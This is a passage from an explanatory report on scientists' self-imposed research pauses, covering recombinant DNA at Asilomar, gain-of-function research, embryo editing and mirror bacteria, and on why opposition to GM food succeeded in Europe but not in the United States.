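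## Scientists who paused their own research, from recombinant DNA to mirror life

The biologists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA in the 1970s were doing the experiments themselves, so they could slow the technology by agreeing to stop, whereas opponents of nuclear power had to persuade or obstruct the people who built reactors. In 1974 the biologists halted some of their work for about seven months.

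Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA in a test tube, then insert it into a host cell, usually a bacterium. The host copies the foreign DNA each time it divides, which gives researchers large amounts of a single gene and sometimes of the protein it encodes.

### How the pause came about

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He then meant to put the combination into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan through one of Berg's students and telephoned him to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed the *E. coli* step. (Fredrickson had directed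 the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, during most of the controversy.)

The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics and put them into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA."

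The next morning, the participants voted in about half an hour to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the conference chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked the Academy to set up a committee that could recommend "specific actions or guidelines should that seem necessary," but they did not propose a halt.

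The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. By then, other scientists were requesting plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that carry foreign genes into a cell. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was "really shocked" that some of them planned the same kind of tumor-virus experiment he had given up.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (July 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins to bacteria that lacked it. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. For experiments that would insert other animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that colleagues think carefully first. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called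 for an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signers, who included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, acknowledged that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk."

### Why the pause held

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed." Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for a federal bioethics commission, also reports no known violation. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed. But scientists get credit for a discovery only when they publish it, so a researcher would have had to disclose a forbidden experiment to benefit from it.

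There were also few laboratories, and most of the people who could do the experiments knew each other. Many of them depended on Cohen's plasmid and Boyer's enzyme, and both men had signed the letter. No company had yet invested in the technique, so there was nobody to organize opposition to the pause over lost profits.

Most of these laboratories, including some in Europe, also relied on the NIH for money. The NIH awarded grants on the advice of other scientists in the field, who would have known if an applicant had ignored the halt. In a later case, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several grants after he put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy in 1980, in violation of US rules. He also resigned as chair of his department, and for three years he had to attach the report of the investigation to his grant applications.

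The request was modest. It covered only two types of experiment, which left researchers plenty of other work, and the promised meeting meant the halt would probably be short. Even a scientist who thought the danger imaginary could comply without giving up much. Because all these conditions were present at once, the case can't show which were essential.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The promised meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, from February 24 to 27, 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from US institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organizers chose whom to invite and did not seek official representatives of governments or scientific bodies. Reporters could attend if they published nothing until the meeting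 ended.

The only way for the scientists to learn whether the experiments were dangerous was to do some of them. *Trust in Science*, which compares Asilomar with the later debate over editing human embryos, notes that microbes made this harder because they can escape from a laboratory and multiply. The participants proposed containing them with biological barriers as well as physical ones such as filtered air. The biological barriers were bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and several groups began designing these in unscheduled workshops during the conference.

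Lawyers at the meeting warned that scientists might face expensive lawsuits if someone was hurt, which made some of the skeptics more cautious. On the last day, the participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. The published version, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), let most research resume with containment matched to its estimated risk, on a scale from minimal to high. It kept a halt on work with highly dangerous microbes or toxin genes, and on cultures of more than 10 liters that could make harmful products.

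The NIH adopted the conference's draft as interim rules, then replaced it in June 1976 with detailed guidelines that it described as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explained that each permitted experiment needed a level of physical containment (P) and, for work with *E. coli*, a level of biological containment (EK).

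| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for working with microbes |
| P2 | Special procedures and equipment to limit accidental escape |
| P3 | Controlled access, with air pressure kept below that of the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated facility with air locks, showers, and treatment of waste and exhaust air |
| EK1 | K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with existing plasmids or viruses |
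| EK2 | A weakened system in which no more than one in 100 million cells should keep the foreign DNA alive in nature |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals or people |

Cloning random pieces of mouse DNA, for example, required P3 and EK2. The guidelines also prohibited six kinds of experiment, including using DNA from smallpox virus, making genes for botulinum toxin, and deliberately releasing any organism containing recombinant DNA.

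These rules slowed some research much more than the seven-month pause had. By January 1977 the NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems, and nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert went to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to clone the human insulin gene, because that work required P4 conditions. Contamination with rat DNA ruined the attempt. Meanwhile Genentech, founded in 1976, made human insulin with a synthetic gene, which the guidelines treated more leniently.

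The guidelines were a condition of funding, not a law. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that they first applied only to NIH-funded research, and that other federal agencies later agreed to require them for research they funded. Private companies could choose whether to follow them.

Compliance was good but imperfect. Early in 1977 two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat genes for insulin and growth hormone in a plasmid that the advisory committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan attributes the breach to confusion between approval and certification, fierce competition and an understaffed NIH office. One researcher destroyed the bacteria carrying the insulin gene, then cloned the gene again with a certified plasmid that was technically inferior and less safe. The university announced the cloning in May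 without mentioning the first attempt, which a reporter for *Science* revealed in September.

### The public enters in Cambridge

The scientists had hoped that regulating themselves would reassure people, but a public warning from leading biologists also alarmed them. After a local weekly in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published an article about Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory, the city council held a hearing on June 23, 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. The audience overflowed the room at this hearing and at a second one on July 7.

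Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to keep the research out of the city. At the second hearing, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended. Science for the People, an activist group that wanted a national halt, objected in *Current Opinion* (1976) that research already under way at Harvard and MIT could continue. It argued that if NIH had misjudged the risks, this supposedly safer work might be more dangerous, because scientists were doing it with almost no physical barriers.

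The council also created a review board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he had filled it with residents. He thought scientists would already have opinions about the dispute and a stake in its outcome, and that a board that included supporters and opponents would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. His choices included a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board.

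The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council rejected Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban before accepting the board's main proposals. The council then passed the ordinance 9 to 0, with Vellucci in favor.

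The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines legally binding on everyone in the city. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and their laboratories could be closed. The ordinance set up a city biohazards committee, required a community representative on each institution's own committee, and banned any experiment that needed more containment than P3 and EK2. The ban covered the random cloning of human DNA, which required P4 or EK3 under the 1976 guidelines.

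Cambridge's public process delayed Harvard's plans for several months and then made the research more secure. In 1981 the council voted 8 to 1 to pass an ordinance aimed mainly at private companies. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that the chairman of the biohazards committee believed the biotechnology company Biogen was still interested in moving to the city. Biogen did move there, and Cambridge became one of the world's main biotechnology centers. Clear local rules evidently did not drive companies away, although the companies may have come mostly for the universities.

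### Why Congress did not act

Other towns were considering their own rules, and a federal law seemed certain. Protesters at a National Academy of Sciences meeting in March 1977 sang "We shall not be cloned." Cook-Deegan counts sixteen bills over several years, none of which passed.

Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created an independent national commission to regulate the research, and would have let states and towns set stricter rules. Universities, worried by events in Cambridge, wanted federal law to override local rules, as a House bill largely did. Scientists who had supported the 1974 pause now organized against Kennedy's version. At the 1977 session of the same New Hampshire conference, 137 of them signed a letter warning Congress that excessive regulation would harm research. The American Society for Microbiology and several universities also lobbied hard.

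New evidence helped them. Infectious disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the K-12 strain was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Stanley Cohen reported that bacteria could sometimes recombine DNA from different species inside living cells, which suggested that laboratory combinations were less novel than people had thought. Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill that September. The next year a House committee approved a bill, but the full House never voted on it.

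The NIH guidelines also weakened the case for a law because they already covered most of the laboratories that had frightened people. The thermostatic model predicts this when a partial measure takes effect. Opponents of regulation also needed to win at only one veto point in Congress.

In December 1978 the NIH exempted several classes of experiment and reduced the containment required for many others. It also added more members of the public to its advisory committee. NIH scientists then tested the original fear by exposing mice to *E. coli* that carried DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumor virus. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Further revisions in the early 1980s exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12.

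Some critics thought the NIH loosened its safeguards more because of commercial interest and foreign competition than because of the evidence. Both pressures were growing at the time, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the new data. But the Asilomar statement had said that safeguards should be strict at first and change as scientists learned more. Years of experiments without a known illness from a recombinant organism gave the NIH a good reason to loosen them.

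### What Asilomar left out

Some scientists thought the guidelines were too weak. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer wanted much broader restrictions, though the National Library of Medicine notes that Berg and Singer criticized him for allowing what they considered recombinant DNA experiments in his own laboratory.

A more lasting criticism concerns which questions the organizers chose to discuss. At the opening session, David Baltimore told participants that biological weapons and genetic changes to people were outside the meeting's scope. Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy who sat on the Cambridge review board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the scientists had turned a dispute about the control of a new technology into a technical problem of laboratory safety, which they were the obvious experts to solve.

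In 2015 Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha made a similar argument against using Asilomar as a model for governing gene editing. They objected that a small group of scientists had decided in advance which risks mattered and had left out the environmental and social questions that later caused fights over genetically modified crops. Hurlbut has also criticized the lesson many people drew from Asilomar, that scientists should identify a technology's problems and law should follow.

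The record partly supports the critics. The conference program included a session on ethical and legal concerns, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how a 1973 meeting at Asilomar had touched on the social implications of genetic engineering. But the 1975 statement is almost entirely about containment. It mentions that "serious problems may arise" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and proposes no way to deal with them.

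Berg later defended the narrow agenda as deliberate. The immediate question was whether particular experiments could safely resume, and the participants argued even about that until the last morning. If they had also needed to agree on the ethics of altering human genes, they would probably have left without agreeing on any rules. This is a good defense of the meeting as a way to end a pause, but it doesn't justify treating the meeting's conclusions as a judgment on the technology as a whole. The Cambridge board's conclusion wasn't such a judgment either. Its members were outsiders who broadly agreed with the NIH, but the city had asked them only whether P3 research might harm public health.

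### Later pauses in biology

The 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause cited gain-of-function research and changes to the human germline (DNA that children inherit) as earlier examples of restraint. Both cases lacked some of the conditions that helped the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In January 2012, after two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such work. The halt lasted about a year. A series of federal policies followed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

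In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House suspended new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. It asked scientists who already had grants to pause such work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, but the agency allowed 10 of them to resume before the pause ended. In December 2017 the government lifted the suspension and introduced a special review for proposed experiments that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. President Trump ordered another suspension in May 2025, pending a new policy.

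The government could stop this research quickly because it was paying for it, but it could not do the same to privately funded work. As an earlier example, Cook-Deegan describes how the United States effectively refused federal money for research on in vitro fertilization from 1980, while private clinics carried on with fees and donations. By withholding the money, the government also gave up its best means of influencing how the clinics did the research.

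Editing human embryos is harder still to control through funding. By the mid-2010s the gene-editing tool CRISPR had become cheap enough for thousands of laboratories and clinics to use. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. But in November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that he had created twin girls from edited embryos. He had disabled a gene called *CCR5* to try to make them resistant to HIV.

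Scientists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously but disagreed about what to do next. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, proposed that governments commit to a temporary moratorium on edited babies. Others preferred to define standards for a responsible trial. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so, renewing the provision each year.

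Cook-Deegan warned in the 1990s that people sometimes use "moratorium" to mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban." The US provision is an annual rule with no stated condition for ending it. Such a rule may be sensible for a practice that many people reject on moral grounds, but it places a heavier burden on researchers than the 1974 letter did.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognize their targets partly by shape, so they might fail to detect it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants without these usual checks on bacteria.

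In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger of mirror bacteria, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. *Biological risk from the mirror world* says they recommended that nobody create these bacteria, even in a highly secure laboratory, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They would reconsider only if strong evidence showed that the organisms would be safe.

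As in 1974, some of the scientists who gave the warning had been working toward what they now opposed. The field was small, and a mirror bacterium was probably decades away, so few careers and no products depended on it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders have confirmed they will not support research aimed at creating mirror life. The scientists who gave the warning believe no one is now trying to make it. The pause seems to be holding for now, though it has required very little sacrifice.

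Scientists agree less about the research that leads up to a mirror cell. According to BBC Science Focus, mirror versions of proteins last longer in the body and may provoke weaker immune reactions, which could make them useful as drugs. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had built several of the necessary parts, including enzymes. But Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that a whole organism is far beyond present science. Zhu and others think calls for a broad moratorium on early-stage work are premature.

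Scientists also question parts of the risk assessment. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one member's complaint that the warning had said too little about how the immune system might respond and which existing drugs might work. Settling these questions by testing a mirror bacterium would require making one, and the scientists who issued the warning, unlike those at Asilomar, do not trust containment to make that safe.

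Governments have so far mostly sought advice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders first, then national or international regulation of the key enabling technologies. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that rules should come early because mirror life has no practical benefit to weigh against its risks. In a survey of professionals for the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, 80% said governments should already be considering regulation. Only 27% wanted a ban at this stage on research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, while 31% opposed one and 42% were unsure.

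## Why opposition to genetically modified food won in Europe but not in the United States

The scientists at Asilomar left agriculture off their agenda, and for the next twenty years most Europeans gave little thought to genetically modified (GM) crops, plants whose genes scientists have altered, sometimes by adding genes from other organisms. The first GM crops to sell widely were designed to help farmers. Some tolerate a weedkiller that kills the weeds around them. Others, known as Bt crops, make a bacterial toxin that kills insect pests.

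In 1996 the European Union (EU) approved imports of American genetically modified (GM) soybeans. By the summer of 1999 most large supermarket chains in northern Europe had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the EU had stopped approving new GM crops. By then American farmers were planting about half their soybean land with GM seed. Nobody had shown that an approved GM food had made anyone ill, and scientists broadly agree today that these foods are safe to eat.

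### How three events alarmed Europeans

The European Commission, the EU's executive, promoted agricultural biotechnology from the 1980s as a clean technology that would keep European farming competitive. A 1990 directive required a risk assessment before anyone released a GM organism, but officials accepted the hazards of intensive farming as normal, as *Making Europe Unsafe for Agbiotech* (Levidow, 2009) explains. Officials also required no special label, and American exporters mixed GM and conventional soybeans, so shoppers would have eaten GM food without knowing it.

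Three events then came within a year. After years of telling people that beef was safe, the British government announced in March 1996 that "mad cow disease" (BSE) had probably spread to humans as a fatal brain disease. Cattle had caught it from feed that contained animal remains, after regulators relaxed the rules for heating such feed. A European Parliament report accused the Commission of covering up the problem to protect the beef market.

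The first shipments of GM soybeans arrived that autumn. The French newspaper *Libération* ran the headline "Alerte au soja fou" (mad soya alert), and Greenpeace activists in rubber dinghies briefly held up ships at several ports. A few weeks later the Commission approved a Bt maize for import and cultivation, although France was the only government in favor.

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. According to *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000), newspapers first celebrated the achievement, but within a day they were using phrases like "Hitler's dream", and within three days they were writing about eugenics and designer babies.

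BSE and Dolly had no bearing on whether GM soybeans were safe. An abnormal protein causes BSE, and cloning a sheep does not change a crop's genes. But shoppers can't test soybeans themselves, so they rely on officials, who had just been badly wrong about beef. According to *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003), scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood had already convinced many people in France that companies and authorities sometimes ignored health risks to protect economic or political interests. After such failures, it was reasonable to trust official assurances less.

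BSE also gave campaigners a comparison that everyone understood. BSE and genetically modified food both seemed to involve an unnatural shortcut that made food production more efficient but put an invisible hazard into ordinary meals. Greenpeace made this argument explicitly in 1997. Dolly contributed to a different fear, that the first uses of biotechnology were early signs of something much worse. Gaskell found this fear in interviews and surveys.

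Environmental organizations campaigned with small farmers who feared dependence on multinational seed companies, and with consumer groups that did not oppose GM food but wanted it labeled. All of them could support labeling. Bonny notes that the campaign also rescued Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble, which gave the branch a reason to continue campaigning.

### What the opinion surveys measured

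The best evidence of the change in opinion comes from the Eurobarometer, a series of surveys for the European Commission. Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and something to encourage. Gaskell and other researchers counted people as opponents if they called it risky and answered no to the other three questions. Supporters answered yes to those three, whether or not they saw a risk. The table gives opponents as a percentage of the two groups combined, using the support figures from *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006).

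| | 1996 | 1999 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 46 | 65 | 71 |
| Greece | 51 | 81 | 88 |
| United Kingdom | 33 | 53 | 52 |
| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | 52 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | 26 |
| Whole EU (15 countries, then 25 in 2005) | 39 | 53 | 58 |

(Some accounts give 51% for Britain in 1999, but the survey tables show 53%.)

These figures leave out about half the sample, because they exclude everyone who skipped a question or gave some other combination of answers. People often misquote them as shares of the whole population. Among all the people interviewed, opponents rose only from 20% in 1996 to 24% in 1999, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. Much of the change was therefore a loss of support, with more people giving mixed or incomplete answers. Simpler questions showed stronger opposition. In a 2001 survey that Bonny cites, 71% of Europeans agreed with the statement "I do not want this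 kind of food."

The 1996 interviews took place in October and November, more than six months after the BSE announcement, and many Europeans still supported GM food then. The shock of BSE therefore cannot by itself explain the later fall in support. It probably made people receptive to the campaigns and news coverage of the next three years. Because so many events happened close together, the surveys can't show how much each contributed.

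### How supermarkets closed the market

Campaigners mostly lobbied regulators until the mid-1990s, when those in Britain turned to the companies that sold food. *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004) argues that the structure of the food industry was a main reason they succeeded. Researchers such as Kitschelt, who studied nuclear power, had already examined how political systems help or hinder protest. Schurman extended this idea to the economic, organizational and cultural features of industries. A campaign can succeed without persuading the company that makes a technology if it persuades a customer on which that company depends.

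Supermarkets had much more to fear from shoppers than Monsanto, the American company that developed the GM soybeans, because Monsanto sold seed to farmers. In 1992, supermarkets in Britain sold about a third of packaged groceries under their own names, compared with 18% in the United States. A chain that puts its name on a lasagna gets the blame if customers distrust an ingredient. Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, found that the growth of these own-brand products made retailers more vulnerable to consumers' concerns and quicker to respond to them.

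The supermarkets also gained almost nothing from GM ingredients. Suppose a chain earns £4 of profit a week from each regular customer, and GM soy saves it a penny a week per customer. If one customer in 400 goes to a competitor, the chain loses the entire saving. (These figures are invented, but the real savings were small too.) Campaigners could therefore make GM ingredients unprofitable without persuading a majority of shoppers, and the chains had to guess how many lost customers that would take.

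Iceland, a small British frozen-food chain, was the first supermarket to act. In *We really were Doing It Right on GM food*, its founder, Walker (2019), recalled announcing in March 1998 that its own-brand food would contain no GM ingredients from May 1. His technical manager at first said this was impossible, because soy was in so many foods and American suppliers said they could not keep GM and non-GM soy apart. The company eventually found other suppliers, and sales rose. Walker takes much of the credit for what followed and is not a neutral source, but Gaskell also describes other supermarkets following a small chain, more to protect their competitive position than for safety reasons.

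When supermarkets took genetically modified food off the shelves, the decision seemed to confirm people's fears. People in Gaskell's focus groups reasoned that the food must have been unsafe all along.

By 1999 every large British grocery chain had promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer joined Carrefour of France, Migros of Switzerland, Delhaize of Belgium and others in a consortium to buy non-GM grain. Buying together secured their supplies and kept them from competing over whose definition of "non-GM" was strictest. Unilever and Nestlé, two of the largest food manufacturers, also moved away from GM ingredients in Europe. Shoppers generally paid nothing extra for the non-GM products.

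The pressure then passed down the supply chain. German retailers told French farmers that they would not buy GM maize. The Dutch dairy industry effectively rejected herbicide-tolerant maize as cattle feed because it worried about customers abroad. French farmers could legally plant some Bt maize, but few did when they were unsure of finding a buyer. Seed companies lost their European market even though these products were not banned.

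This mechanism also worked in countries where public opinion was not hostile. In Spain, 70% of those counted in the 1999 survey supported GM food. But French companies owned all or part of three of the largest Spanish chains and brought their policies with them. By early 2000, Spanish food retailers were excluding GM ingredients too. In the Netherlands, only a quarter of those counted in the survey were opponents when retailers asked their suppliers to label GM ingredients in 1999. The request led most suppliers to change their recipes. Dutch opposition doubled over the next six years, and the withdrawals may have contributed, as they seem to have done in Britain.

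According to the publisher's summary of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, some of the world's largest companies also cut their spending on agriculture in the late 1990s, concentrated on a few crops or sold their agricultural divisions. Low crop prices and a wave of mergers were pushing companies in the same direction, so protest does not account for all of the decline. In *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies* (2010), Schurman and Munro also blame the industry's conduct. Its managers had invested millions, shared their scientists' excitement, and marketed the crops with hype and "some hubris," which outraged the activists and helped their cause.

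### How five governments stopped approvals

Supermarkets could refuse to sell an approved product but could not prevent new approvals. EU rules gave that power to member governments. A company applied to one government, and if that government was satisfied and no other objected, the product could go on sale throughout the EU. If another government objected, the Commission proposed a decision and the governments voted on it, with larger countries casting more votes. Approval needed 62 of the 87 votes. If the governments did not decide within three months, the Commission could approve the product itself, as it had done with the Bt maize.

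The directive let governments temporarily restrict an approved product if they had reason to think it dangerous. Austria and Luxembourg banned the Bt maize in early 1997, and other countries later introduced restrictions. The EU's scientific committee found no new evidence to support Austria's bans, but Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the Commission was unlikely to go to court soon while public suspicion was growing.

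Each government had its own reasons. Austria was promoting organic farming, Denmark wanted to keep weedkillers out of its drinking water, and Italy wanted to protect local specialty foods. In Britain, the government's conservation advisers feared that stronger weedkillers would harm wildlife on farms, and in 1998 ministers delayed commercial planting to allow three years of field trials. In the trials, fields of GM sugar beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, while fields of GM maize had more. Part of the environmental concern was well founded, though it was about how farmers would use the crops, not whether the crops were safe to eat.

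France changed its position the most. It had sponsored the Bt maize in 1996, but by late 1998 it was refusing to approve a GM oilseed rape that it had also sponsored. Critics had accused the government of putting companies ahead of science, and the Confédération Paysanne, a left-wing farmers' union, had made GM crops a symbol of threats to small farmers and good food. The larger French farmers' union wanted access to the crops, but its members were not yet earning much from them, so they had little to defend.

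In June 1999 environment ministers met in Luxembourg to revise the 1990 directive. In the *Statement by the Danish, Greek, French, Italian and Luxembourg delegations* (1999), five governments tied any new approvals to EU rules on labeling GM ingredients and tracing them through the supply chain. They cited "the need to restore public and market confidence." Together they held 30 of the 87 votes, enough to block any approval, since approval required 62.

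EU ministers rejected a formal moratorium after more than 20 hours of talks, but their agreement effectively halted GM approvals until a new law was in place, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999). The EU had not approved a GM crop since April 1998. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) reported that Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the result a de facto moratorium, though "legally-speaking we cannot call it that."

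The five governments could block a vote, but they could not legally stop the Commission from approving products by default. BioWorld reported that the Commission objected that it had a "clear legal obligation" to keep processing more than a dozen pending applications. It still did not force any through. All its members had resigned that March over mismanagement, and imposing an unpopular food would have reminded people of BSE. The moratorium therefore depended partly on the Commission's political weakness, and might not have held in 1996.

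The EU passed a stricter directive in 2001 and rules on labeling and tracing in 2003. In May 2004 it approved a GM sweet corn for import, ending the moratorium. Shops still sold little GM food, and Levidow found that the retailers' boycott continued a decade after it began. This is good evidence that commercial pressure had an effect of its own, although the new labels also discouraged sellers.

### Why the United States differed

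American activists tried similar tactics with much less success. In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro (2009) compared the British and American movements and concluded that the British one effectively closed the country's market for GM food, while the American one had a negligible impact. They attributed this largely to differences between the two countries' food industries and the cultures in which those industries operated.

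*Reading Summaries (9)* (2017), a reader's blog post, gives figures from their article. The four largest food retailers accounted for more than 70% of grocery sales in Britain but only 27% in the United States, which also had nearly four times as many supermarkets. British campaigners could change most of the market by persuading a few companies. American retailers sold fewer products under their own names, competed more on price and convenience, and tended to side with food manufacturers in opposing labels on genetically modified food.

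American regulators had also settled their approach earlier. In 1986 the federal government decided to regulate biotechnology through existing agencies and laws, and in 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would generally treat GM foods like other foods, without special labels. A federal approval covered the whole country, and a state that disliked a GM crop had no equivalent of Austria's ban or France's votes.

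Without labels, shoppers could not easily avoid GM food, and many didn't know it existed. In a 1999 Gallup poll cited in *Consumer Concerns About Biotechnology* (2000), half of Americans had heard or read little or nothing about biotechnology. Their calm in the late 1990s therefore partly reflected inattention rather than approval.

Trust mattered too, though it is harder to measure. The United States had no food scandal comparable to BSE in those years, and Schurman and Munro thought Americans were more inclined to trust regulators and companies. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) reviewed earlier studies and found it a compelling explanation that people in rich countries opposed GM food because they distrusted the institutions that produce and regulate it. But they also cite a later poll in which only 19% of Americans thought scientists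 understood the health effects of GM food very well, so the crops stayed on sale in the United States without deep public trust in experts.

GM crops were already growing on millions of acres in the United States when the European protests became news there. Abandoning them would have cost farmers, grain traders and food manufacturers money. Few people in Europe faced such losses, because the protests began before farmers there had planted the crops on any scale.

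The same groups could later organize against labeling. In 2012 food and biotechnology companies spent about $46 million to defeat a California ballot measure that would have required GM labels. Vermont passed its own labeling law, but Congress preempted it in 2016 with a weaker national rule that lets companies provide the information through a scannable code instead of printing it on the package.

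Pressure also worked in American markets that a few large buyers controlled. Around 2000, McDonald's and other large companies told their suppliers they did not want Monsanto's insect-resistant potato, and Monsanto stopped selling it in 2001. In 2004 Monsanto also shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat, after farmers in the United States and Canada warned that they would lose customers in Europe and Japan. But most GM maize and soy went into animal feed, oils and sweeteners, and no single buyer had the same control over them.

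### Whether Europeans are simply more cautious

Gaskell and colleagues found little support in surveys from 2005 for the popular explanation that Europeans fear new technology and Americans don't. Europeans were about as optimistic as Americans about computers and biotechnology in general. They considered nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of molecules, more useful than Americans did, and had more confidence in its regulation. Opposition to GM food was the exception, and the researchers found no evidence that it reflected a wider disenchantment with science.

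Europeans opposed some uses of biotechnology far more than others. In 1999 only 13% of those with a consistent view opposed using GM bacteria to make medicines such as insulin, compared with 53% for GM food. Europeans accepted risks when they saw a benefit. Gaskell considered usefulness the weak point of the first GM foods, which offered shoppers almost no benefit.

In 2005, Americans saw GM food as much more beneficial and less risky than Europeans did. But Canadians' views were fairly similar to Europeans', and Canada has been one of the world's largest growers of GM crops since the 1990s. Attitudes like Europe's were evidently not enough to stop the technology in a country with different regulators and a large farm export industry.

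Many opponents felt a deeper unease about GM food. In the 1999 survey, 84% of opponents said they dreaded the idea of it, and in Slovic's work dread made people want stricter regulation of other hazards. But half of the supporters who saw no risk in GM food agreed that it threatened the natural order, so this belief did not always lead to opposition. A general difference in caution between Europeans and Americans also cannot explain the timing, since European support was much higher in 1996 than in 1999. Campaigners could draw on the unease, and the structure of the food industry and the EU's voting rules made it effective.

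### What the opposition left alone

European livestock continued to eat GM feed. The EU grows far too little protein for its animals, so it imports tens of millions of tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, mostly from countries where nearly all the crop is GM. Meat, milk and eggs from these animals need no GM label. Some British chains tried to extend their non-GM policies to feed, but several, including Tesco, dropped the requirement for poultry in 2013, when non-GM soy had become scarce. Walker called feed the "only compromise" that Iceland and most other retailers had made, but it is a large one, because animals eat most of the soy that Europe uses.

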